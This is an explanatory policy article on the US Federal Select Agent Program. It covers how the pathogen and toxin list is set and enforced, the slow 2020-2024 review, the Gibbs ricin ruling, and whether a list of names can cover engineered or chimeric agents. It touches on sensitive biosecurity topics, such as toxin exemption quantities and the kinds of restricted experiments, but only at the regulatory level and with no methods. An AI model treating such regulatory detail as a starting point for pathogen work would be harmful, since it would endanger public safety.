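# The Federal Select Agent Program's case for regulating dangerous pathogens by list

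## What the select agent list is and what legal force it has

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) controls who in the United States may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs it jointly with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture (USDA). Their rules apply to a published list of pathogens and toxins, called "select agents". As of December 2025 there were 63 of them, including the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, and the toxin ricin. A laboratory that keeps a select agent without registering or having an exemption breaks federal law, but the same law does not cover unlisted agents, even if they are just as dangerous.

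Critics of regulating by list argue that a list of names cannot keep up with engineered, synthetic or AI-designed agents. Many of them would prefer risk-based regulation, in which a laboratory's duties depend on an assessment of how dangerous an agent or experiment is, whether or not the agent is listed. CDC and USDA have not defended the list in any one document. They give their reasons in various guidance documents and in the preambles to their rules, where an agency explains the rule and answers public comments. Much of the dispute depends on what the law already covers, which is more than the names alone suggest.

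### The 2002 Act and its criteria

In 1995 a microbiologist obtained three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, by misrepresenting the reasons for the purchase, and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025), Congress was troubled by how easily a person could legally obtain such organisms, and in 1996 it told HHS to draw up a list and regulate transfers. The anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people, led to two more laws. The USA PATRIOT Act defined who may not have access to select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 gave the program its present form, which regulates possession and use as well as shipment.

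The part of the 2002 Act that concerns human health now stands in the U.S. Code under the title *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*. The HHS Secretary must establish and maintain, by regulation, a list of each agent and toxin with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". In deciding what belongs there, the Secretary must consider:

- the effect on human health of exposure to the agent or toxin
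- how contagious it is, and how it reaches people
- whether drugs and vaccines exist against it, and how well they work
- any other criteria the Secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups

The Secretary must also consult other federal departments and outside scientific experts. The Act sets no score or cut-off for "severe", so CDC uses fifteen more specific factors, which it lists in its final rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, December 2024). They include the share of patients who die, how stable the agent is in air, how easy it is to produce, the burden on hospitals and whether the agent can be altered genetically. So officials assess risk when they decide what to list. Once an agent is listed, the laboratory's basic duties follow from the listing.

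A parallel section of the U.S. Code, *Enhancing Controls on Dangerous Biological Agents and Toxins*, gives the Secretary of Agriculture the same task for threats to animals, plants and their products. The list therefore has three parts. CDC alone regulates agents that threaten people, such as Ebola virus and the plague bacterium, and USDA alone regulates those that threaten livestock or crops, such as African swine fever virus. Both departments regulate eight "overlap" agents, including the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus, which threaten both people and animals. A laboratory may register with either agency to hold an overlap agent. If HHS drops an overlap agent from its list, USDA can still keep it.

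### One agent through the system

Today, a university that wants to study *Yersinia pestis*, the organism behind the 1995 case, applies to CDC because the organism is on the CDC-only part of the list. The application names the agents, the people who will have access to them, the rooms and the work. Inspectors then visit to check the information, and the program issues a certificate of registration only after the university has met every requirement. The university must typically renew its registration at least every three years, and it needs approval to add a laboratory room, another select agent or a new line of work. According to the program's latest annual report, 230 entities held registrations at the end of 2024, 193 with CDC as lead agency and 37 with APHIS. The program approved seven new applicants that year, one of which had applied in 2019.

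Everyone who will have access to the bacterium needs a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group that is valid for three years. The FBI looks for "restricted persons", whom the law bars outright, such as people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison or people unlawfully in the country. The government may also limit or deny access to someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of certain terrorism offenses or of acting for a foreign power. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons that year, four of whom appealed without success.

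The program continues to inspect the university after registration, sometimes without warning. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The university needs approval before it can send its plague strain to a colleague at another institution, which must also be registered. Regulators approved 231 transfers of select agents in 2024, two of which involved *Yersinia pestis*.

The university must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a select agent. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for material. A release includes any occupational exposure, so a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal counts. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Of the release reports, 190 came from laboratories outside the registration system. The program found that no release caused illness.

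The program's responses to violations range from a voluntary corrective action plan to suspending all or part of an institution's registration or revoking it. It can also refer serious cases to investigators at HHS or USDA, who may seek civil penalties, and notify the FBI of possible crimes. In 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one entity to APHIS investigators over inventory and record-keeping failures and notified the FBI of 14 matters. Nine of the 14 were the reported losses, and eight of those nine were record-keeping problems.

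The 2002 Act set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for any other person, including an institution. Under *Basis for civil money penalties* in the Code of Federal Regulations, those ceilings apply to each violation, so the total penalty in a case with several violations can be higher. The Federal Select Agent Program's compliance guidance gives the same ceilings, but the amounts in force are higher because a 2015 law requires agencies to raise their penalties with inflation. HHS last raised them in January 2026, by about 2.6 percent, in its *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). The White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the next adjustment in its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, so the January amounts remain in force.

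Settlements can be far below the maximum penalty. In December 2022, a Wisconsin laboratory agreed to pay $30,000 after investigators alleged that it had let two people without current clearance have access to select agents, according to HHS OIG's *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000* (2022). A separate statute, section 175b of Title 18, imposes criminal liability and defines restricted persons.

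### What a name on the list covers

CDC's rules, which appear in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Select Agents and Toxins*, widen some entries on the list and narrow others, so the names alone don't show exactly what the law covers.

A listed agent, such as the plague bacterium, remains a select agent after genetic modification. The rules also cover nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory holding such material must register even if it has no virus particles. For toxins, the rules cover recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids that encode the toxic form, provided that a cell or a laboratory system can express them. The rules have no matching provision for bacterial DNA, so they don't cover purified plague DNA on its own.

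A few entries are closer to descriptions than names. The entry for conotoxins, poisons found in cone snails, is a formula for a chain of amino acids in which several positions can vary. Another covers reconstructed forms of the 1918 influenza virus that can replicate and that contain any portion of the coding regions of all eight gene segments. A third, which CDC added in 2021, describes a class of chimeric viruses, which combine genetic material from two or more other viruses.

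Tier 1 adds security requirements for the most dangerous agents on the list. In a 2010 executive order, President Obama told the two departments to identify the agents that were most likely to be turned into weapons and could do the worst damage, whether by killing large numbers of people or by crippling the economy, essential infrastructure or public trust. The order also asked them to consider shortening the list. The departments added the Tier 1 requirements to their regulations in 2012, with HHS doing so in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012). Plague, anthrax, smallpox and Ebola are all in Tier 1, and 119 of the 230 registered entities in 2024 had registered for at least one Tier 1 agent. The tier lets regulators grade agents by risk, but only agents already on the list.

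An exclusion exempts a strain, a variant or a small quantity of toxin from the rules even though the agent or toxin is on the list. Some exclusions are automatic. They cover dead organisms and agents that nobody has removed from their natural environment. They also cover toxin below a set amount per principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project), provided that anyone passing it on checks and records who is receiving it and why. The limit is 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxin and 1,000 milligrams for ricin. Clade II monkeypox virus, one of that virus's two main branches, is excluded if the holder can show that the virus belongs to that clade.

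For other exclusions, a laboratory must apply to the program with scientific evidence that a weakened strain or a less potent toxin poses no severe threat. The program publishes each exclusion it grants so that others can rely on it. If anyone later restores or enhances the strain's virulence, the full rules apply again. The program received one new request in 2024, for a modified African swine fever virus, and denied it.

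Unlike exclusions, which concern the material, exemptions depend on who holds an agent or how it is used. The most important one protects clinical and diagnostic laboratories. A hospital laboratory that finds plague in a patient's sample does not commit an offense by possessing it. The laboratory must report the finding, then destroy the sample, transfer it to a registered entity, or register to keep it. In 2024, the program handled 1,484 reports of select agents identified in diagnostic work, of which 12 were plague, mostly in animals. The Act also exempts licensed medical products, though the Secretary has some discretion to decide otherwise, and allows 30-day exemptions, renewable once, during a public health emergency.

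Registration does not by itself permit every experiment. For "restricted experiments" a laboratory needs the program's specific approval before it starts, and it may not keep the product of one without approval either. There are three kinds:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, where the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and it could make the disease harder to control
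- making synthetic or recombinant DNA with the genes for an extremely potent toxin (at present only botulinum neurotoxin meets the threshold)
- creating the chimeric viruses that CDC listed in 2021

The university in the example could therefore grow its plague strain under its certificate, but it would need separate permission to make the strain resistant to an important antibiotic. In 2024, the program received two requests that met the definition, both involving botulinum neurotoxin, and approved them.

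### Who has to comply

The regulations apply to individuals and to any "entity", a term that covers government agencies, universities, companies, partnerships and sole proprietorships. They apply regardless of how a laboratory is funded. Of the entities registered in 2024, 36 percent were academic, 29 percent belonged to state or local government, 17 percent were commercial, 13 percent were federal and 5 percent were private nonprofits.

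Most other American oversight of risky biology has a narrower reach. In *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the Congressional Research Service found that, apart from the select agent program, no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable legal penalties. Federal research policies generally bind a laboratory through the terms of a grant or contract, so a laboratory that ignores them risks losing its funding. They mostly don't cover privately funded research. The White House policy of May 2024 on dangerous pathogen research, which a new policy replaced in July 2026, worked this way. It could cover experiments on unlisted organisms, but a company using its own money had no federal funding to lose. The select agent rules do bind such a company, but only if it holds a listed agent.

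### How the list changes

The Act requires HHS to review and republish its list every two years, "or more often as needed", and to make any changes by regulation. To add a virus, CDC therefore has to amend the Code of Federal Regulations, which ordinarily takes several stages.

CDC usually begins with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a public request for views on which agents to add, keep or remove. It then takes the comments to the Intragovernmental Select Agents and Toxins Technical Advisory Committee (ISATTAC). For the review that ended in 2024, the committee met seven times to discuss the comments and consulted other federal specialists. The committee advises CDC, which makes the proposal.

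Next, CDC publishes the proposed rule, justifies each change under the statutory criteria, and opens a second round of comments. After considering the comments, it issues a final rule with a preamble that answers the main points and explains any departure from the proposal. The latest list changes went through all these stages between March 2020 and December 2024 and took effect in January 2025. An agency can act faster by issuing an interim final rule before it takes comments, which it may later confirm or change. CDC did this for the chimeric viruses in 2021.

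USDA conducts its own review under its own statute. The two departments have to act in parallel on an overlap agent because each lists it in its own regulations. APHIS published its companion rule, *Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service December 17, 2024* (2024), on the same day as CDC's.

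## The regulators' case that a list is enforceable and can be updated

In the preamble to the December 2024 final rule, which made the latest changes to the list, CDC answered a commenter who thought the program should stop relying on a list. The commenter said that a list-based approach no longer dealt adequately with biological threats, which include engineered and unknown agents as well as accidents and natural outbreaks. They wanted CDC to consider how easily an agent spreads as well as how ill it makes people, and to move toward a "tiered, risk-based program". CDC replied that it already considers transmissibility, because the statute makes contagiousness a criterion for listing. It also said that the section of the Public Health Service Act that gives it its authority requires it to maintain a list, but that it might consider more tiers at the next biennial review.

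That reply establishes that CDC and USDA cannot drop the list unless Congress changes the law. But this legal obligation does not make a list the best way to regulate dangerous pathogens, and CDC did not say that it did. The Act also leaves the agencies a good deal of discretion over how broadly to word an entry and how many tiers to have, as CDC acknowledged when it offered to consider more tiers.

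The agencies' case on the merits has to come from their decisions about particular agents. Several of those decisions depended on whether a laboratory could tell what the law required of it and whether an inspector could check that it had complied.

### Clear lines for laboratories and inspectors

In a March 2023 final rule in the Federal Register, CDC confirmed its listing of a class of chimeric coronaviruses. An academic commenter had objected that the listing was unnecessary because a guidance document on genetic material already covered these viruses. CDC answered that the guidance only helps laboratories comply with existing regulations, which did not cover the genes of an unlisted virus such as SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19. It added that a guidance document does not have "the force and effect of law".

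An agency can rewrite guidance quickly, but it cannot penalize a laboratory for ignoring advice that goes beyond the regulations. This is a good argument for binding rules but a weaker one for lists, since Congress could in principle write a binding rule that depended on risk. The advantage of a list is that people can find out in advance whether the rule applies to them.

The clarity of a list matters most in criminal law. Under the constitutional principle of fair notice, a person of ordinary intelligence must be able to tell what a criminal statute forbids, and courts can strike down a statute that is too vague. Anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years, even if they mean no harm. A scientist can check the contents of a freezer against the list. If the offense instead covered any agent that posed "a severe threat",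 the scientist would have to guess whether a prosecutor and a jury would think an agent met that description, a question that divides experts. Vague wording can cause trouble even without criminal penalties. Some scientists who favor tighter regulation have complained about it in the federal research policy of July 2026, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

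Fair notice does not require a list for every biological crime, though. Section 175 of Title 18 makes it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to possess any biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, and it names no specific agents. Two Georgia men, Ray Adams and Samuel Crump, went to prison for possessing and conspiring to possess ricin for that purpose, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia announced in *North Georgia Men Sentenced For Plot To Possess A Deadly Biological Toxin*. In Crump's case, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the statute was too vague, holding that it gave fair warning to someone who had castor beans, knew how to extract ricin from them and intended to kill people with it. The select agent program deals mostly with scientists who have no such intention, and the list is the only notice they get.

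CDC also considered clarity in its decision on monkeypox virus. In January 2024 it proposed to replace the entry "monkeypox virus" with one for clade I alone, the branch of the virus that it regulates. It then dropped the idea, in part because common diagnostic tests did not identify the clade. With the narrower entry, neither a laboratory with a positive sample of unknown clade nor an inspector would have known whether the rules applied, whereas under the broad entry the laboratory knows that it has a select agent. CDC also pointed out that it lists no other agent by clade and uses exclusions for the variants it considers less dangerous.

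The broad entry has drawbacks. One commenter, who wanted clade I off the list, warned that listing could make it harder to detect outbreaks early by testing wastewater and could burden poorly resourced health facilities. CDC pointed to the exemption for diagnostic laboratories and said it would need more data before removing the virus.

Botulinum neurotoxin and the *Clostridium* bacteria that produce it are both in Tier 1. CDC proposed moving the bacteria out of Tier 1 and leaving the toxin in, because the bacteria themselves do not normally cause disease. Nine of the 14 commenters on this point agreed and three objected. CDC said the bacteria did not meet the Tier 1 standard, but it kept them in Tier 1. An experiment can involve the bacteria, the toxin and the DNA that encodes the toxin, so laboratories would have had to work out which security rules applied at each step. CDC thought this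 could confuse laboratories and make their compliance harder to assess.

Here CDC chose a rule that was easier to enforce over one that matched its own view of the risk. Laboratories with the bacteria must therefore meet security requirements that CDC does not think the organism warrants by itself. A critic could fairly call this a fault of regulating by category, but a program that separately judged every strain and experiment would face the same kind of boundary problem much more often, and CDC found even one such boundary hard to enforce.

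### The Gibbs case

A 2018 ruling in Georgia, *United States v. Gibbs*, tested how far criminal enforcement depends on exact wording. In February 2017, William Christopher Gibbs drove to a hospital after apparently trying to make ricin and getting some on himself. Police found a bottle in his car whose contents tested positive for the toxin. A grand jury charged him with possessing a select agent without registration. According to Associated Press' *Judge rules North Georgia man's ricin possession didn't break law* (2018), federal judge Richard Story dismissed the charge after Gibbs had spent 20 months in jail. Gibbs remained in custody on other charges.

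Ricin was on HHS's list the whole time, but the criminal statute referred to that list by section numbers that had become outdated, as the House Judiciary Committee explained in its report on the *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019). In 2004 Congress amended the statute to cover agents listed in sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the select agent regulations. Three months later HHS rearranged the regulations and put its main list in section 73.3, which the statute did not mention. Section 73.4 now contained the overlap agents and section 73.5 contained exemptions, and neither section mentioned ricin.

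Judge Story held that the statute defined "select agent" exactly, so he could not read another section into it. Jim White, who quoted much of the order in emptywheel's *In Dismissing Ricin Charge Against White Supremacist* (2018), pointed out that the ruling affected far more than ricin. On the judge's reading, the offense of unregistered possession covered none of the agents that HHS alone regulates, including the smallpox virus, though it still covered anthrax, an overlap agent. The judge suggested that Congress might have had reasons to leave the wording unchanged for 14 years. White thought it absurd that Congress would have lost interest in the entire HHS-only list, and the House committee also said that Congress had not intended the result.

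The mistake had not stopped other prosecutions. In Vermont, Betty Miller pleaded guilty to the same offense, also involving ricin. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont said her sentencing was set for September 6, 2018, about two weeks before the Georgia ruling.

Congress fixed the statute in 2019 by replacing the two section numbers with a reference to all of part 73, which contains all the HHS lists. HHS can now move its lists within that part without changing the scope of the crime. The Congressional Budget Office expected the change to affect relatively few cases.

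The case gives the regulators some support. If a court will not convict someone of possessing ricin, which everyone knew Congress meant to cover, it is hard to imagine one convicting a scientist over an unlisted agent that officials judged dangerous only afterwards. However, the judge based his decision on the statute's definition and did not hold that a risk-based offense would be unconstitutional. The case also shows a weakness of exact listing, since one wrong section number undermined the possession offense for many of the most dangerous human pathogens for 14 years. The registration system did not depend on that number, so the duty to register, the inspections and the civil penalties still applied, and these matter more to the program's ordinary work than the rare prosecution.

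### How long the last review took

The agencies also claim that they can keep the list current. The Federal Select Agent Program says in a fact sheet that it reviews the list at least every two years to see whether agents should be added or removed. But the dates of the latest review, mainly from the agencies' rules and notices, show a much slower process.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
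|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2017 | CDC ends the previous review without changing the list | |
| March 17, 2020 | CDC and USDA ask for public views on a new set of changes | 3 years 2 months |
| December 11, 2020 | CDC's advisory committee holds the last of its seven meetings | 9 months |
| January 30, 2024 | The agencies publish their proposals | 3 years 2 months |
| April 1, 2024 | The comment period ends | 2 months |
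| December 17, 2024 | The agencies publish final rules | 8½ months |
| January 16, 2025 | The changes take effect | 1 month |

The review took four years and ten months from the first public notice to the date the changes took effect. Public consultation and expert advice took up little of that time. The longest gap was between the advisory committee's last meeting and the publication of the agencies' proposal. The COVID-19 pandemic, which was spreading as the review opened, probably explains part of the delay at CDC.

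The two-year deadline binds both departments. In its companion rule of December 2024, USDA said that the review "was initiated within 2 years" of the end of the last one. CDC had used almost the same words in its March 2020 notice. But CDC recorded in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2020) that the previous review had ended in January 2017, more than three years before the public notice. The agencies met the deadline only if they count internal work that began before the notice. USDA's docket for the review has a 2019 number, which suggests that some work had started by then.

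If the agencies can comply by starting a review within two years of the last one, the law sets no limit on how long they take to finish it. Almost eight years passed between the final rule of January 2017 and that of December 2024. That gap does not seem to satisfy a duty to republish the list every two years, although CDC added the chimeric viruses in between.

The removal of three *Brucella* species shows the harm the delay did. These bacteria cause brucellosis, mainly in cattle, sheep, goats and pigs. People can catch it too, but it rarely spreads between them, antibiotics work against it and few patients die. Of the 335 comments CDC received in 2020, 325 supported removing at least one of the species and two favored keeping them. In the second round of comments, CDC received no objections and USDA received two. One objector described an incident abroad in which more than 300 veterinary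 workers were exposed while vaccinating cattle, and some died. USDA answered that such infections are rare in the United States and that antibiotics are widely available. The other objector claimed that one of the species did not cause a real disease and was a pretext for killing bison.

Livestock groups and state veterinarians had wanted the change because the rules impeded research on the disease. According to USDA, the restrictions had effectively prohibited vaccine trials in which animals infect one another naturally, and few couriers would carry samples between laboratories. USDA expected delisting to help, noting that researchers did more work on the fungus that causes valley fever after it came off the list in 2012. Since 2018, USDA's statute has also required it to consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially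 outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. Despite nearly unanimous support and a clear benefit to research, the *Brucella* species stayed on the list until January 2025.

Nipah virus moved the other way, into Tier 1. Nine of the ten commenters opposed this. Eight of them said CDC had not explained why Nipah deserved stricter rules than other listed pathogens in the highest laboratory risk group. CDC cited the virus's ability to spread between people, a fatality rate it put at 40 to 100 percent, and lasting neurological damage in survivors. It added that every laboratory registered for Nipah already held another Tier 1 agent and so had the required measures in place.

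CDC's reasons were sound but not new, since the two scientific papers it cited for them date from 2007 and 2008, several years before the program introduced Tier 1. USDA accidentally left the change out of its own proposal, which nearly made the two departments' lists inconsistent. It corrected the omission in the final rule by adding an asterisk to the virus's name.

In the latest review, the agencies removed five agents, the three *Brucella* species and two that only USDA regulated, and added none. CDC decided against adding four hantaviruses because they spread poorly between people and are difficult to grow in a laboratory, and all nine commenters on the question agreed. Another commenter asked why the list omitted H2N2 influenza, the subtype that caused the 1957 pandemic. CDC explained in general terms how it decides on listings but gave no reason specific to that virus. The review is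 therefore better evidence that the agencies can remove agents than that they can add them promptly. Late removal holds up research, while late addition leaves a dangerous agent outside the law. CDC can make urgent additions faster through an interim final rule, as it did for the chimeric viruses in 2021.

The program can make some changes without a new rule. The list includes Junín virus, which causes Argentine hemorrhagic fever, but the program excludes a weakened strain used as a vaccine. After CDC confirmed that certain modifications made this strain more dangerous, the program announced in its *2024 SA Grams* (2024), a series of notices to laboratories, that strains with those changes are select agents. A notice was enough because such modifications automatically end an exclusion. Notices can adjust the limits of an existing entry, but they cannot add a new agent to the list.

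CDC also uses quantitative risk models to set limits for toxins on the list. When it doubled the amount of conotoxin a scientist may hold without registering, from 100 to 200 milligrams, it relied partly on Department of Homeland Security models of how many people an attack with a given quantity could harm. In those models, conotoxins were about as lethal as other toxins with much higher limits. So the agencies already do some of the risk assessment their critics want, but they still have to turn the result into a fixed number or a named entry before it binds anyone.

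### The next review and the postponed rule

The January 2024 proposals also included changes to how the program works, such as new requirements for treating laboratory wastewater and checking high-containment facilities. USDA reported that commenters had legal, operational and policy concerns about many of them. Both departments then split the proposals in two, which CDC said was to avoid unnecessary delay to the list. The program's summary, *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, described the remaining changes as "still in progress and under deliberation".

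Neither the second rule nor a new version of the list seems close. The White House budget office reviews significant regulations before agencies publish them, and it reviewed USDA's 2024 rule on the list. In late October 2026, its online register of pending reviews, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, had 173 items, and none was a select agent rule from CDC or USDA. The two-year period since the last republication ends on December 17, 2026. Under the agencies' interpretation of the law, they could still meet that deadline by starting a review, but they are very unlikely to republish the list by then.

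## Whether a list of names can cover synthetic and chimeric agents

Even if CDC and USDA republished the list on time, it would not cover dangerous agents that matched none of its entries, and critics expect genetic engineering to produce more of them. A pathogen's danger depends on what it does to its hosts, how easily it spreads and how well drugs and vaccines work against it. A species name is only a rough guide to these properties, and an organism built in a laboratory may not belong to any named species.

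### The critics' case

In 2006 a federal advisory body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, warned that DNA synthesis (manufacturing DNA to order) was making it easier to acquire pathogens without a live sample. It also thought that natural variation and genetic engineering blurred the boundaries of the listed species, and that synthetic biology might one day produce pathogens unrelated to any known pathogen. The board wanted experts to study whether the government could replace the list with a system based on an organism's properties, such as virulence, as predicted from its genes.

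In the resulting report, *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), a National Research Council committee confirmed much of the biology behind the critics' case. A single species often has both harmful and harmless members, and no one trait makes a microbe a pathogen. One microbe may kill many of the people it infects but spread poorly, while another spreads easily and causes only mild illness. Genes that could make an organism more dangerous can come from any kind of organism, including plants and people.

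The National Research Council committee nevertheless defended listing agents by name as "a reasonable model" and called the regulations "appropriately backwards-looking". In its view, the program exists to make known dangerous pathogens harder to get, and it works best on existing stocks that pass from one registered laboratory to another. The committee thought that regulating wholly new pathogens was no more the program's job than controlling access to new natural diseases, and that laboratory and clinical safety measures were a better defense against both. This is a reasonable account of the program's purpose, but it was easier to accept in 2010, when the committee could also say that nobody was able to design a new pathogen.

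More recent critics focus less on biology and more on how institutions behave. In a June 2026 briefing paper, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complained of "stagnated lists" that prevent more flexible assessments of risk. It compared federal biosecurity to searching only under the streetlight, because each agency notices only the problems its existing tools can handle. It described the attitude that the select agent program produces among researchers as "because I'm not using a select agent, I don't have to worry". The paper gives no evidence of how common this attitude is, but if it is common, the list does some harm beyond omitting agents, because it leads people to assume that unlisted ones are safe.

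The federation accepts that hazard lists are appropriate when officials already know how dangerous something is. Its main proposal is a new federal capability, possibly a new agency, that would identify a concern, then design and test a rule to deal with it. The paper sets out seven requirements for such a body, but none is a legal definition of a dangerous agent that could replace the list.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, places laboratory regulation under prevention, alongside the governance of AI models, biological data and DNA synthesis. If those other controls work, the select agent list does not have to cover every new agent by itself.

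Edward You, who worked on biosecurity at the FBI, helped develop federal guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, a magazine linked to the National Academy of Sciences, he recalls that the experts listed worrying sequences but did much less to understand what customers intended. Replacing a list with a risk-based definition of an agent would not solve that problem, because intent is not a property of the agent.

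### The rule on chimeric coronaviruses

CDC's clearest attempt to list an engineered agent concerned two coronaviruses. SARS-CoV, which caused the 2003 SARS outbreak, was already a select agent, but SARS-CoV-2 was not and still isn't. CDC worried that someone would add part of the first virus to the second and produce a virus that spread like SARS-CoV-2 and caused disease as severe as SARS.

The existing rules did not cover such a virus, because it would be a modified version of an unlisted one. The rules on genetic material did not cover it either, because they applied to most of a listed virus's genome but not to a single gene, as CDC explained in the Federal Register in 2023. A laboratory could therefore have made the virus without registering.

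CDC said it could not predict how infectious or virulent these viruses would be, and treated this uncertainty as a reason to act quickly. Agencies may skip advance notice and comment for "good cause", and the HHS interim final rule took effect on the day it appeared, November 17, 2021. Laboratories had one month to report any of the viruses they held and until mid-February to register. The process was far quicker than an ordinary review, but the rule came nearly two years after SARS-CoV-2 emerged.

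The new entry covers chimeric viruses rather than a named species. The viruses must result from "any deliberate manipulation" of SARS-CoV-2 to add genetic material for SARS-CoV virulence factors, which are genes or genetic changes associated with a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Coverage thus depends on the starting virus, what someone added to it and whether they did so on purpose. If the two viruses mixed naturally in an infected animal, the resulting virus would seem to fall outside the entry, even if it were identical to a laboratory virus that the entry covers. An inspector might need the laboratory's records as well as its samples to tell whether the rule applied.

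According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on these viruses, altering a single unit of SARS-CoV-2's genetic sequence could be enough to make it a select agent, if the alteration affects a virulence factor and makes the virus more like SARS-CoV. A virologist would presumably still call the altered virus SARS-CoV-2.

The rule also made creating these viruses a restricted experiment, which needs prior approval. In this provision, CDC added the words "or vice versa", which extend it to adding virulence factors from SARS-CoV-2 to SARS-CoV. CDC did not explain the addition in the preamble, but the structure of the regulations suggests a reason. A modified SARS-CoV is already a select agent, so the reverse product needed no new entry on the list. But without the extra words, a laboratory registered for SARS-CoV might not have needed specific approval for the experiment, even though it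 could produce the same dangerous combination.

CDC received three comments on the interim rule. One academic opposed it, arguing that existing guidance was enough, that the listing would slow research and so leave the country less prepared for disease, and that CDC had not followed federal rulemaking standards. CDC responded to the point about guidance and repeated why it considered the viruses dangerous, but it did not address the objections about research and procedure.

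The other two commenters, one from a university and one from industry, wanted clearer definitions of "virulence factor" and "chimera". CDC agreed, defined virulence factors in the preamble of March 2023, and published guidance with examples. The broad definition covers genes that affect how well a virus infects, spreads, evades immunity or resists vaccines. By using the term, CDC made an entry on the list depend on a judgment about what genes do. This introduced some of the vagueness that lists are supposed to avoid, and laboratories have to rely partly on guidance to determine what the entry covers.

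By September 7, 2022, almost ten months after the rule took effect, no laboratory had applied to work with the viruses. CDC had known of only one registered laboratory that was interested in making such a virus, and it expected so little demand that it put the likely total cost of the rule at $276, mainly for paperwork. With one potential applicant, there might well have been no applications even if the process had been effortless, so their absence does not show that the rule frightened researchers away or that it was unnecessary. The laboratory may have dropped the idea because of the rule, because it lacked money, or because it found a better experiment, but CDC did not report the laboratory's reasons. The number of applications also would not show whether anyone had moved the work abroad or ignored the law.

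The National Research Council's 2010 committee had written that experience with an agent was the only reliable guide to its danger, and it saw chimeric genomes as beyond the scope of the regulations. CDC went further here, reasoning without such experience from what it knew about the two parent viruses. So the program can regulate an engineered agent before it has caused any harm, provided that officials can describe it in advance.

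However, CDC's remedy covered only one pair of viruses. The legal problem CDC identified, that a single gene from a listed virus is not itself regulated, is not specific to coronaviruses. To cover other combinations the same way, officials would have to foresee each one and write an entry for it.

### A list is not the same as a taxonomy

The statute requires a list but does not say that each entry must be a species, though critics often object to a list of species names. Many entries in *HHS select agents and toxins*, in the eCFR, an online version of the regulations, are not species.

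| Basis of the entry | Example | What brings an agent within it |
|---|---|---|
| Species | *Yersinia pestis* | Belonging to the species, including modified forms |
| Genus | *Ebolavirus* | Belonging to any species in the genus |
| Ability to make a toxin | *Clostridium* species that produce botulinum neurotoxin | Producing the toxin, whichever *Clostridium* species it is |
| Sequence | Certain conotoxins | Matching a set pattern of amino acids |
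| Manipulation | SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeric viruses | Resulting from a deliberate change of a specified kind |

The rules on toxin genes also cover more than named species, since a working gene for a listed toxin is still regulated after it is moved into a harmless microbe.

CDC could use broader entries more often, but probably only up to a point, because it must justify each listing under the statutory criteria and because broad descriptions give less warning. To check a freezer against an entry for "any virus altered to spread more easily," a scientist would first have to decide how easily each virus spread. Such an entry would have most of the disadvantages of a risk-based rule. The federal research policy of July 2026 defines some of its scope by outcomes like easier spread.

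Before the December 2024 rule, CDC proposed replacing the entry "Ebola virus" with the genus *Ebolavirus*, and ten commenters agreed. One of them also asked CDC to make clear that any strain similar enough to the genus was a select agent, whether natural or made by people. HHS made no change in response, but noted in the rule that the regulations would apply to any virus "classified as being a member of the genus".

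Listing the genus *Ebolavirus* covers new natural species without another rule, which is an advantage over naming each one. Its coverage of artificial strains is less clear, because CDC did not say how similar a strain must be to belong to the genus or who would classify it. If a laboratory had modified a known member of the genus, the provision on modified agents would normally apply. A more distant construct might raise the 2010 committee's question of how similar two sequences must be to share a name.

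Another commenter pointed to progress in reverse genetics, a set of methods for recovering a live virus from copies of its genetic material, and said the program should consider controlling nucleic acids that people could use to create select agents, "in part or in whole". This would mainly have extended the rules to smaller parts of a genome than they already covered. CDC again made no change, but it conceded that newer technologies were making it "less difficult" to create dangerous agents synthetically. It promised to review the risks further, without giving a date or saying what it might do.

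CDC did not explain its caution, but it had some reason for it. Many laboratories use fragments of viral genes that cannot cause an infection by themselves, and regulating every fragment could bring much ordinary research under rules written for live pathogens. CDC's concession still matters to the argument over lists, because the program relies mainly on controlling who has physical stocks of a pathogen, and that protects less as it becomes easier to make a pathogen without a stock.

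### Classification by sequence

The 2010 committee had to identify the scientific advances that would let the government regulate organisms by properties predicted from their genes. It concluded that prediction was being confused with classification. Prediction means working out from an unfamiliar genome whether the organism would be dangerous, while classification means deciding whether a genome is similar enough to that of a known select agent to count as that agent.

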